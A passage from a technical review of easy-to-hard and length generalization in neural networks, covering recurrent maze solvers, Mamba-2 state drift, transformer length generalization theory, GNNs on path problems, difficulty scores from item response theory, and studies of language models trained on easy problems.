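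The network doesn't fully match dead-end filling, because it often fails when the start has several neighbours and dead-end filling doesn't. Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but these networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their errors no longer pointed to any recognizable algorithm.

Like the easy mazes, the larger ones had no loops, so a network could solve them with a method that works only without loops. Success on them therefore doesn't show that the network learned to solve mazes in general.

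Knutson and colleagues also found that the network usually doesn't settle into a fixed state, although Bansal and colleagues had described it as doing so. On most mazes it eventually alternates between two states, both of which give the correct route. A program that runs the network until its state stops changing would never finish on these mazes.

### States that training never reached

A step that works for 30 iterations can fail later because the network's state has moved outside the range it had in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, make this case for recurrent language models such as Mamba-2, which read a text one token at a time and store everything in a state of fixed size:

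new state = A · (old state) + B · (new token).

In training, the state starts at zero and the text ends after a fixed number of tokens, often 2,048. Suppose one entry of the state keeps 0.9999 of its value at each token and gains 1. It reaches about 1,850 by the end of a training text, 5,600 after 8,192 tokens, and eventually nearly 10,000. The state becomes out-of-support even if the tokens in a long text are ordinary. In a real Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

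Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call this the unexplored states hypothesis. It fits their finding that models trained on longer texts extrapolate better. Models trained for longer on short texts extrapolated worse. One model extrapolated well at first and lost the ability only after seeing more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the early states.

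For a more direct test, they gave trained models 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states. They then measured how well the models predicted text at positions up to 32,000.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | No repair | No repair |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | No repair |
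| Final state from a different text | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| State from the previous part of the same text | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |

The repair worked better when the starting states were more realistic. The third method needs no long texts because it carries the state over from one short text to the next, resetting it only 10% of the time. By the end of a text, the state has passed through about ten texts on average, or some 20,000 tokens. With 500 training steps, models trained on 2,048 tokens kept their accuracy up to 128,000. The progress training of Bansal and colleagues is similar in that it also starts from states the network itself has produced.

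A model that ignored everything but the last 2,048 tokens could also make stable predictions, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested tasks that depend on distant tokens. After training with fitted noise on texts of 2,048 tokens, the 780-million-parameter model could always find a five-digit number hidden in 256,000 tokens. Copying was harder for a small model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens. At length 300, it copied only 27% of the tokens correctly, or 47% when it had trained with passed-on states. Familiar states are evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned the right step or if the state is too small to hold the string.

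### Copying and parity in transformers

A transformer has no such state. It processes all the tokens of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, outputs one token, adds it to the input and starts again. Each output token therefore gets the same number of layers, however long the input is. Yet on some tasks, transformers can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, which researchers call length generalization.

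Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, offer a rule for predicting which ones. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, and a program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions. According to their conjecture, a fully trained transformer is likely to length-generalize under three conditions:

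- a single transformer can represent the correct rule for all lengths;
- the rule has a short RASP-L program;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and fails elsewhere.

Whether a transformer can copy strings longer than those it was trained on can depend on whether tokens repeat. If every token in a string is different, as in "a c d b", the next token of the copy is whatever followed the current token in the original. After writing "c", the transformer finds the earlier "c" and outputs "d". This rule works at any length, as long as there are enough different tokens. In "a b a a b", however, "a" is followed once by "a" and twice by "b", so the transformer has to track its position in the string, which takes the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L excludes. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 tokens, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly,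 but when the strings had only two kinds of token, they failed on lengths beyond those in training.

Transformers fail to extrapolate on parity for another reason. The obvious method goes through the bits one by one and flips the answer at every 1, but a fixed number of layers can't carry out an unlimited number of steps. The transformer could instead count all the 1s at once and decide whether the total is odd, but longer strings can have totals that did not occur in training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was no better than chance on strings five tokens longer than those in training.

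Parity became learnable when the transformer wrote down its intermediate results. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, it writes "even, even, odd, even, even", with one label for each bit. Each new label then requires at most one flip, and the written text stores the current parity exactly. With this format, most networks trained on lengths above 35 were perfect at length 50. The transduction experiment on parity was similarly easy because the anchor left only one step to do. But the format has to suit the transformer. For finding the most common token in a string, written steps that look natural to a person made length generalization worse.

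Addition illustrates the third condition. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens a tenth of the time with random digits. The chance that it passes through ten columns in a row is one in ten billion, so random training sums almost never contain long carries. Transformers that wrote the answer from left to right failed on such carries until Zhou and colleagues trained them on sums with carries of every length. When transformers wrote the answer from right to left, with labels to match up the digits, each step needed only the previous digit, and most networks trained on more than 40 digits handled the longest carries at 50 digits.

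All these tests go only slightly beyond the training length. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically, so the existence of a short RASP program doesn't imply that training will easily find it.

A transformer can also take more steps if its layers are looped, as in the maze networks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) considers problems that can be solved by repeating a RASP-L program, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. Copying, parity and addition are examples. The looped model was trained only on final answers, with the number of loops varying by problem, and it had better length generalization than the baselines. The designer still has to know how the number of steps grows with the input. *DART* (2026) attributes the difficulty of easy-to-hard generalization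 to the imbalance between the few valid solutions and the many invalid ones. It addresses this with adversarial training, without a new architecture or a learned rule for when to stop.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Zhou and colleagues never fully formalized RASP-L, so failing to find a program for a task didn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a precise language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes/no results. It can use position only to look a fixed distance back or to recognize repeating patterns, such as every second position. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, it counts each letter and compares the counts.

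Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n tokens and treat a task the same way wherever it appears in a longer text. It keeps those that give exactly the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, then picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest among them. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for position-based attention between distant tokens.

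If the task has a C-RASP program, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the algorithm the learner chooses by testing on inputs of up to n/2 tokens is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. This follows because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

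No real training process matches this learner, which has to be right on all of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits. Gradient descent doesn't search for the least complex transformer either, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual starting weights have an effect similar to that of the penalty on distant attention. Their transformers also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the spreading of attention over long inputs.

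The guarantee provably doesn't apply to copying arbitrary strings. If the input is split into two halves of N tokens each, the transformers covered by the theorem can use at most C·log N bits of information from the first half when processing the second, where C doesn't depend on N. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N. If C were 20 and N were 1,000, the limit would be about 200 bits, but copying would require 1,000. The guarantee fails for long addition for the same reason.

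This argument can't exclude parity, because one bit is enough to record whether the first half had an odd number of 1s. Huang and colleagues prove separately that parity has no C-RASP program. A C-RASP program can check whether a string's length is even, since that only requires recognizing every second position. The theorem doesn't show that models must fail on tasks outside C-RASP when the length doubles.

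In the experiments, transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and finally tested on inputs of 101 to 150. They length-generalized on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four, one of which only requires checking that the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". The results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. However, the researchers chose each network's settings by its accuracy on lengths up to 100, which someone with labels only for inputs of the training length couldn't do.

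### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem gives no value for N₀, so a user can't tell whether 50 tokens are enough. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives bounds on the training length from a simulation argument. If short inputs can reproduce a transformer's internal behaviour on a long input, a transformer that is right on the short inputs is also right on the long one. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that a bigger model or more examples often make little difference to length generalization, so the usual scaling laws don't help predict it.

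*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) considers both length complexity (how long the training examples must be) and sample complexity (how many are needed). Its bounds depend on both and cover multi-layer transformers with fixed numerical precision. Longer examples reveal more of the behaviours the model has to learn, and more examples help it learn those behaviours more reliably.

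Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of a's and b's contains at least 30 a's. With 6,000 tokens of training data, we could have 300 strings of 20 tokens or 100 strings of 60. No 20-token string contains 30 a's, so a model that always outputs "no" fits the shorter strings perfectly, and even a million of them wouldn't help. A little over half of random 60-token strings contain at least 30 a's, so the longer strings rule out that model. But choosing the longer strings requires knowing that the answer changes at 30 a's.

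### Labelling the next size up

If nobody can label longer problems, the model might label them itself. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) applies this idea to arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation. A transformer learns from correctly labelled short problems, answers slightly harder ones, and then trains on its own answers. Each round extends the training range a little, so the model never has to extrapolate far at once. An unmodified transformer reached problems far beyond its original training range this way. The steps could grow larger from round to round, and pretrained models progressed faster.

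The danger is an "error avalanche" (the paper's term), in which wrong labels make the next model worse and that model produces more wrong labels. Errors add up even if the error rate stays constant. If each round spoils 1% of the answers that were still correct, only about 60% are correct after 50 rounds.

The procedure therefore filters the labels before training on them. One filter checks the length of an answer, which can catch a sum with missing digits. Another takes a majority vote among models. If three models each err independently on 5% of problems, at least two are wrong on only 0.7% of problems.

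Voting doesn't help when the models share an error. For example, ReLU networks that have learned x² between −1 and 1 all continue it past 1 in nearly the same straight line. They agree on wrong labels just past 1, the next networks fit those labels perfectly, and every later round extends the same line. Self-training can extend a procedure that is already correct just past the edge of the training range, but agreement between the models doesn't show that it is correct there. Showing that requires an outside check, such as following a proposed route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit.

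## Deciding what changes when a problem gets harder

A problem can get harder in several ways, and an assumption that covers one may be useless for another. A user has to identify the property that changes, called the difficulty axis, before choosing an assumption.

| What changes | Assumption that could cover it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Larger numbers | Linear continuation, alone or inside an aligned network | Each learned step is linear, and training covered the directions in which its inputs grow |
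| Larger instances | Algorithmic alignment | The same local step solves the problem at every size |
| More steps | Repetition of a learned step | The step stays correct in every state that a longer run reaches |
| New combinations of known parts | Additive or low-rank structure | The combinations seen in training determine the new one |
| A step absent from all easy problems | None | – |

Real problems often change in several of these ways at once, as shortest paths illustrate.

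### From shortest paths to longest paths

Suppose a GNN that aggregates with a minimum has learned shortest paths on small graphs with positive edge weights. Its module M receives a neighbour's distance d and the weight w of the connecting edge, and should output d + w.

Multiplying all the weights by 100 is the easiest change, because M only has to extrapolate linearly. Raising only some of the weights is a little riskier, because the ratio of w to d can leave its training range, and M may not be linear as that ratio changes.

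Transduction is less suited to this change. Suppose a solved graph has two routes to the goal, with lengths 7 and 8. If the first grows by 0.5, the shortest distance also rises by 0.5. If it grows by 2, the shortest distance rises by only 1, because the second route is now shorter. Comparison with the solved graph is simple only while the same route stays shortest, and no finite sum of products describes the switch exactly for all lengths.

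A graph with more nodes brings three changes. Nodes can have more neighbours, which the minimum handles. Routes can have more edges (up to 999 in a graph of 1,000 nodes, compared with 19 in a graph of 20), so the network needs more rounds. Distances grow while the weights of single edges don't, which gives M new ratios of edge weight w to distance d. If the training weights were between 1 and 5 and the distances at most 10, w was never less than a tenth of d. At a distance of 100, an edge weight of 1 is a hundredth of d. The training graphs of Nerem and colleagues include the extreme case, edges of weight 0.

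Extra rounds also magnify small errors. Suppose M has learned 1.01·d + w and every edge has weight 1. For a node five edges from the source, the network computes a distance of about 5.1 instead of 5. For a node a hundred edges away, it computes about 170 instead of 100. A test on slightly larger graphs would hardly reveal the problem.

Bellman-Ford still works with negative edges, but the training data may not show whether the network has learned it. Suppose one-way roads lead from S to A with weight 2, from S to B with weight 3, and from B to A with weight −2. The shortest route to A goes through B and has length 1. Bellman-Ford gives A a distance of 2 in the first round and corrects it to 3 − 2 = 1 in the second. Dijkstra's algorithm permanently fixes the distance of the nearest remaining node at each step, so it fixes A's distance at 2 before using the road from B. The two algorithms give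 the same final distances on every graph without negative edges, so correct final distances on such graphs can't show which algorithm a network would follow here.

Even a network with the structure of Bellman-Ford can fail on negative edge weights. M might have learned d + |w|, which a ReLU module can represent exactly and which is correct for every positive weight. Training never included the direction of negative w, so it did not meet the coverage condition in Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues. Small graphs with negative edges are easy to label, so a user can add some to the training set.

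If a cycle has a negative total weight, each trip around it shortens the route. The problem then makes sense only for simple paths, which visit no node twice. Reversing all the signs turns finding the shortest simple path into finding the longest one.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum is not enough to find the longest path. Suppose one-way roads lead from S to A (length 1) and from S to T (length 5), and a two-way road of length 1 joins A and T. The longest simple path from S to T is the direct road, with length 5. Repeating the update with a maximum gives the following values.

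| Round | A | T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |

The 7 comes from the route S, T, A, T, which visits T twice. Further rounds keep raising the values. To exclude such routes, the update would have to store which nodes each route has used. A 20-node graph has about a million sets of nodes, and a 60-node graph has about 10¹⁸.

Finding the longest simple path is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A GNN that repeats a fast local update once per node runs in polynomial time, so we should not expect it to be right on all larger graphs, however well it does on small ones.

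This limit concerns the worst case. In a graph without cycles, the update with a maximum is exact, because no route can return to a node. A network may also do well on typical graphs, as FloydNet did on the travelling salesman problem at up to twice its training size. If only the weights change, and all grow by the same factor, the same path remains the longest. So a network that had learned longest paths on graphs of ten nodes might extrapolate to larger weights and still fail on larger graphs.

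### From longer sums to new constructions

What changes in a longer sum depends on how the network receives the numbers. If 47 and 85 arrive as two quantities, then 4,781 + 8,519 has larger numbers, and linear continuation could cover it. If they arrive as digits, each digit is still between 0 and 9, but there are more columns. The network then has to repeat the carrying step more often, so a user should check whether it can repeat that step more times than it did in training.

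In column addition, the next step is always to add the next column, but in a ten-step word problem the solver also has to choose each step. If three steps look plausible each time, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. The rule for choosing steps therefore has to extrapolate, and each step has to remain correct.

The arrangement of the steps matters too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The models generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen arrangements of the operations. However, the models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeper ones, and remained less reliable on expressions that branch to the right,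 such as a − (b × (c + d)), than on others of the same depth. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to commit to the subtraction before it has worked out what to subtract.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that separately tests three kinds of change: harder versions of a familiar problem, new combinations of familiar skills, and problems that need a new tactic.

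One of their combinations shows why knowing two skills separately may not be enough to solve a problem that combines them. The training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers or for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of the polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. A solver who compared their real roots would find none in common, because the first polynomial has only the root 1 and the second has 2 and −2. But both polynomials are divisible by x² + 1, which has no real roots. Euclid's method of repeated division, which works for whole numbers, also finds this divisor when applied to the polynomials. Neither an additive nor a low-rank model of the two skills would supply the idea of applying it that way.

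In another pair of problems, the test calls for a different tactic from training. In training, the solver counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases by the number of c's gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. In the test, the words have n letters, and there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases takes very long as n grows, so it is easier to start with the 3ⁿ words that unlimited copies would allow. The limit rules out only the three words that repeat one letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

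Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on easy problems and tested it on three kinds of new problem. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 53 percentage points on logic puzzles one level harder than those in training. Accuracy rose by about 6 points or less on most new combinations, and mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new tactic. This order fits the classification, but the model was small, and larger or newer models may do much better.

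A proof can require an object that is not in the question. The standard way to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° is to draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The three angles then fit together along that line. If every easy exercise can be solved using only the lines already in the figure, a solver that never adds a line can get them all right, but it can't learn from them which line to add for the triangle proof.

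None of the assumptions fills this gap. Linear continuation has no suitable quantity to extend, and a designer can't align a network with an algorithm whose steps are unknown. Transduction needs a solved problem that differs from the new one in a familiar way. The method of Netanyahu and colleagues also requires a representation in which subtraction is meaningful, and it is unclear what the difference between two proofs would be. A system might still find the construction by search or by luck, but its success on the easy exercises is no reason to expect that it will.

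### Why a difficulty score is not an axis

Many benchmarks sort problems by a single difficulty score. Researchers often estimate it with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that solver i answers item j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp( −(θᵢ − βⱼ) )),

where θᵢ is the solver's ability and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If the ability is higher by 2, the probability is 88%.

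The logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)), is θᵢ − βⱼ. A table of these log-odds, with a row for each solver and a column for each item, has rank 2, as *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use a more flexible version in which the log-odds are proportional to aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ, where bⱼ measures how easy the item is and aⱼ measures how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. This is still a sum of two products, so the table's rank is still at most 2.

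Low rank makes it possible to fill in missing entries, as with the parcel prices earlier. Suppose solver A has a 73% chance on item 1 and a 27% chance on item 2, and solver B has a 95% chance on item 1. The log-odds are about 1, −1 and 3. Under the Rasch model, the difference in log-odds between two items is the same for every solver. A's log-odds are 2 lower on item 2 than on item 1, so B's log-odds on item 2 must be 3 − 2 = 1, or a probability of 73%.

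This is a prediction for an unseen combination, but it doesn't include the answer to item 2. Most IRT methods also estimate from graded responses, so somebody must already know the right answers. *Identity-Link IRT* tries to avoid the need for an answer key by scoring models against each other.

Two problems with the same difficulty score can require very different things of a network. Suppose half of all solvers get a 40-column sum wrong, and half fail to prove a theorem whose proof needs an extra line. The sum only requires more repetitions of a known step, but the extra line may require a new one. Qu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a single ability value for each model may be too simple for benchmarks that cover many skills.

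Difficulty scores predict failure rates to some extent. Kordi and colleagues estimated scores for six datasets using existing results from thousands of language models. They then tested models from a newer family that they had left out of the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily as the scores rose. A user could therefore learn which problems a similar model will probably fail more often, but not whether the numbers, the steps or the ideas are responsible.

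### Where people and models disagree

A score also depends on who the solvers are. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 language models as exam candidates, used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for them, and compared this with the difficulty for real students. *RIDE* (2025) made a similar comparison using 35 models and a human rating scale for competition mathematics. Kordi and colleagues used simpler human measures, such as the number of steps in a solution.

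The table gives the rank correlation between each of these measures and difficulty for models. A correlation of 1 means that ordering the problems by the measure gives the same order as ordering them by difficulty, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Problems | Human measure | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH competition problems | Length of the answer | 0.56 | Kordi and colleagues |
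| GSM8K school word problems | Number of steps | 0.49 | Kordi and colleagues |
| SAT mathematics | Students' results | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | Human rating scale | 0.34 | *RIDE* |
| US medical licensing exam | Students' results | 0.13 | Li and colleagues |
| MATH competition problems | Number of steps | −0.08 | Kordi and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | Length of the answer | −0.28 | Kordi and colleagues |

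Kordi and colleagues found that models tended to have more difficulty with school word problems that took more steps, but found no such relationship in competition problems, where the ideas may matter more than the length of the solution.

The low value for the medical exam partly reflects a ceiling. About three quarters of its questions were each solved by more than 90% of the models, which left little to rank. These questions include 70% of the third that students found hardest, compared with 32% on SAT mathematics. In both exams, most models failed the same question in at most 1.3% of the third that students found easiest.

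Some comparisons show more agreement between human and model difficulty. Qu and colleagues estimated how difficult 500 MATH problems were for 140 models. The median difficulty rose with the human-assigned level, from 1 to 5, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry. This doesn't contradict the low correlation for the number of steps, since Kordi and colleagues didn't use these levels for MATH. Qu and colleagues also found that difficulty varied more within the higher levels, so the assigned level is least informative for the hardest problems. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), earlier studies also found that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

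A newer model can do well even on problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. The models were generally more accurate on puzzles with more correct human judgments, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single cause.

Similarly, the meta-analysis *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that short answers that human graders disagree on are not reliably harder for language models to grade.

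When a model is trained on problems that people find easy, a problem that people find hard may still contain nothing new for it, in which case solving that problem is not evidence of extrapolation. Also, when two problems have the same human difficulty rating, one may require a step that was absent from the training data.

### How much hard work consists of familiar steps

Optimists can point out that most hard work is a long series of ordinary steps. A long proof consists of short inferences that a student could check, and even the triangle proof is routine once the extra line is there. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly defines skills as reusable parts of a solution and uses a graph to describe how they depend on each other. If training covers every part, a hard problem is only out-of-combination. The Countdown results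 show that models can sometimes combine familiar parts in ways they haven't practised.

Pretraining strengthens this argument. Even if all the labelled problems are easy, a language model has usually been trained on a huge amount of other text first. The proof about the triangle is in many textbooks, so a step missing from the labelled exercises may still be in the training support as a whole.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways pretraining could help. The model could learn useful nonlinear functions from unlabelled data beyond the labelled range. It could also learn similar internal representations for inputs with similar meanings, so that a new problem falls inside the range of the labelled ones, much as sine and cosine features do for a periodic function. They suggest, without proving it, that this may explain why pretrained models such as BERT, an early language model, are robust.

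The best reply to the first argument is that finding the right series of steps is often the hard part. Every classical construction in geometry consists of straight lines through two points and circles around one point through another. A figure with 10 points allows up to 45 such lines and 90 such circles, which makes about 2.5 million sequences of three steps, even without the new points where the lines and circles cross. Knowing the basic steps is therefore little help without a good way to choose between them, and a network may not learn one from easy problems with short solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped more with longer combinations than with other kinds of new combination, but particularly when they were close in length to those in training.

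A user can rarely establish whether pretraining included the missing step. If nobody has solved the problem, the step may not exist in any text. Problems with similar representations can also differ greatly in difficulty. "Find the shortest simple path" and "find the longest simple path" differ by one word, but for graphs with positive weights the first is solvable in polynomial time and the second is NP-hard.

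The optimistic case is therefore strongest when the steps are standard and someone can check each one, because any mistakes will then be noticed. It is much weaker when a problem may need a new idea and nobody can check the answer.

Training on easy problems can also make a model worse at problems it could already solve. Before any reinforcement learning, the model in OMEGA's matrix-rank test solved about 70% of the problems that needed a new tactic. After training on problems that the familiar tactic could solve, it did better on those, but its accuracy on the problems that needed a new tactic fell by 30 percentage points.

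## Reading the evidence from language models trained on easy problems

Researchers test easy-to-hard generalization directly by training a language model on problems below some level of difficulty and testing it on harder ones. The published results look contradictory, partly because different groups made different comparisons and varied different properties of the problems.

### Ten easy examples instead of ten hard ones

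The best-known optimistic result is from early 2024. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues mainly used Llama-2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In most of their tests they didn't change its parameters, but put eight or ten solved examples in front of each question. They measured accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and with no examples, and computed

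supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

This is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
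| StrategyQA, trivia | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Only the ARC estimate is precise, and the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. The ratio is hard to estimate when the gap is small. Across all MMLU questions, for instance, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48% to 57%, so there were only about nine points to recover.

In GSM8K and StrategyQA, the harder questions need more steps. In ARC and MMLU, they come from a higher school grade, which mostly means that they require more knowledge. No assumption about extrapolation would explain how a model could learn the facts for college questions from high-school ones, so it must have learned them in pretraining. It must have learned skills there too, because eight worked examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5% to 56%, and eight examples are too few to teach a network arithmetic.

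Hase and colleagues also think that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. They tested whether the examples merely showed the model how to format its answers. Trivially simple examples in the right format worked significantly worse than the best real examples in three of four comparisons.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For college science questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples 57%. Easy data can still be the better choice when the labels for hard questions are unreliable. On MMLU, a classifier trained on easy questions with 10% wrong labels did better on hard questions than one trained on hard questions with 20% wrong labels.

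### Evaluators trained on levels 1 to 3

In a 2024 study of competition mathematics, Sun and colleagues trained generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score them, on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH problems. They expected evaluators to do better than generators on levels 4 and 5, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

The generator writes many solutions to each question, and a weighted vote picks the final answer, with each solution's weight depending on its score from the evaluator. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on the harder levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set covering all five levels. In programming, using an evaluator trained on introductory exercises to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved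 from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition-level problems, the share rose from 0% to 3%.

This fits the theory of out-of-combination inputs. A level 5 solution may be longer or combine more ideas, but each of its steps may be no harder to check than a step at level 3. But the evaluator can only choose among the solutions it receives, so even a perfect evaluator helps only if the generator is sometimes right. If the generator is right once in a hundred attempts, 1,024 attempts almost certainly include a correct solution.

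Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator to train generators by reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions from all five levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Imitating solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |

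The last model outperformed an earlier one trained on all levels, with 34.0% against 33.0% overall, and the paper emphasizes this comparison. But judging from the percentages, the test set had about 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, and the three models in the table solved 36, 39 and 42 of them. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning helped mostly on easy problems, for which the model already had labels. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out problems from all five levels, so they did use some answers to hard problems.

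### Ten bins of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into ten equal bins by model-based difficulty score. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

Most of the gains were in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few but much worse from the sixth bin on. On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference to the others. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for Qwen models but slight for most bins with Llama models. When training and test problems were far apart in difficulty, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

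Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. But they asked whether easy training is better than no training, while Hase and colleagues asked whether it's as good as hard training, and the same model could produce both results. If training on hard problems adds two points and training on easy ones adds one and a half, easy training recovers 75% of the gap between no training and hard training but hardly improves the model. Kordi and colleagues left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, because the problems would have been identical, so their data don't directly show how much improvement was possible.

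Some of the losses may also come from the fine-tuning itself. The ARC bins held only 117 problems each, and the models went through them five times. On MATH, fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model significantly worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written. The tests also limited answers to 256 tokens, which may be too few for a long solution. But none of this easily explains why accuracy fell with distance in both directions, so the decline is probably real.

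A difficulty score doesn't separate the difficulty axes, so this experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

### Changing one property at a time

Researchers who generate their own problems can control what makes the problems harder. Sun and colleagues (not the 2024 group) did this for mathematics in their OMEGA experiments. For the simplest kind of change, they trained their Qwen model on levels 1 and 2 of a problem type and tested it on level 3.

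The large improvement on logic puzzles mentioned earlier was not typical. In geometry, training raised accuracy by 31 percentage points at the trained levels but only 8 at level 3. For greatest common divisors, where the level depends on the number of digits in the answer, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. At level 5 it stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

Extrapolation should be possible for greatest common divisors, because Euclid's method repeats the same division step for numbers of any size. Training evidently didn't lead the model to use this repeated structure reliably. The small networks trained on classical algorithms often failed in the same way.

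Extra steps caused fewer difficulties in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026). Qwen models trained on 802 planning problems with complexity scores of 14 or lower improved on harder planning problems under every training method except ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning helped most. But when the problems came in a different representation, such as code instead of plain language, performance barely changed or got worse. We would expect these results if the models had learned a repeatable step that worked only on inputs in a familiar form.

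*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three rotations also solved cubes scrambled with four or five. This extrapolation is mild. Once the model has undone two of five rotations, the cube is in a state that training could have produced, so the model only has to extrapolate for the first two moves.

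Extrapolating to deeper structure seems to be harder than extrapolating to greater length. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small transformers on problems of one size and structural depth, which they learned to solve nearly perfectly. They did badly on longer problems and worse on problems with a deeper structure. Writing out the intermediate steps almost always helped, as it did with parity.

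All these studies need a baseline, because models usually score lower on harder problems however they were trained. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tests models on deduction problems and defines a generalization gap as accuracy at the trained difficulties minus accuracy at higher ones. But the models' accuracy already fell with difficulty before any training, so a gap does not prove that transfer failed. A fairer measure is how much training improved accuracy at each difficulty level.

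### Longer puzzles and the dispute about them

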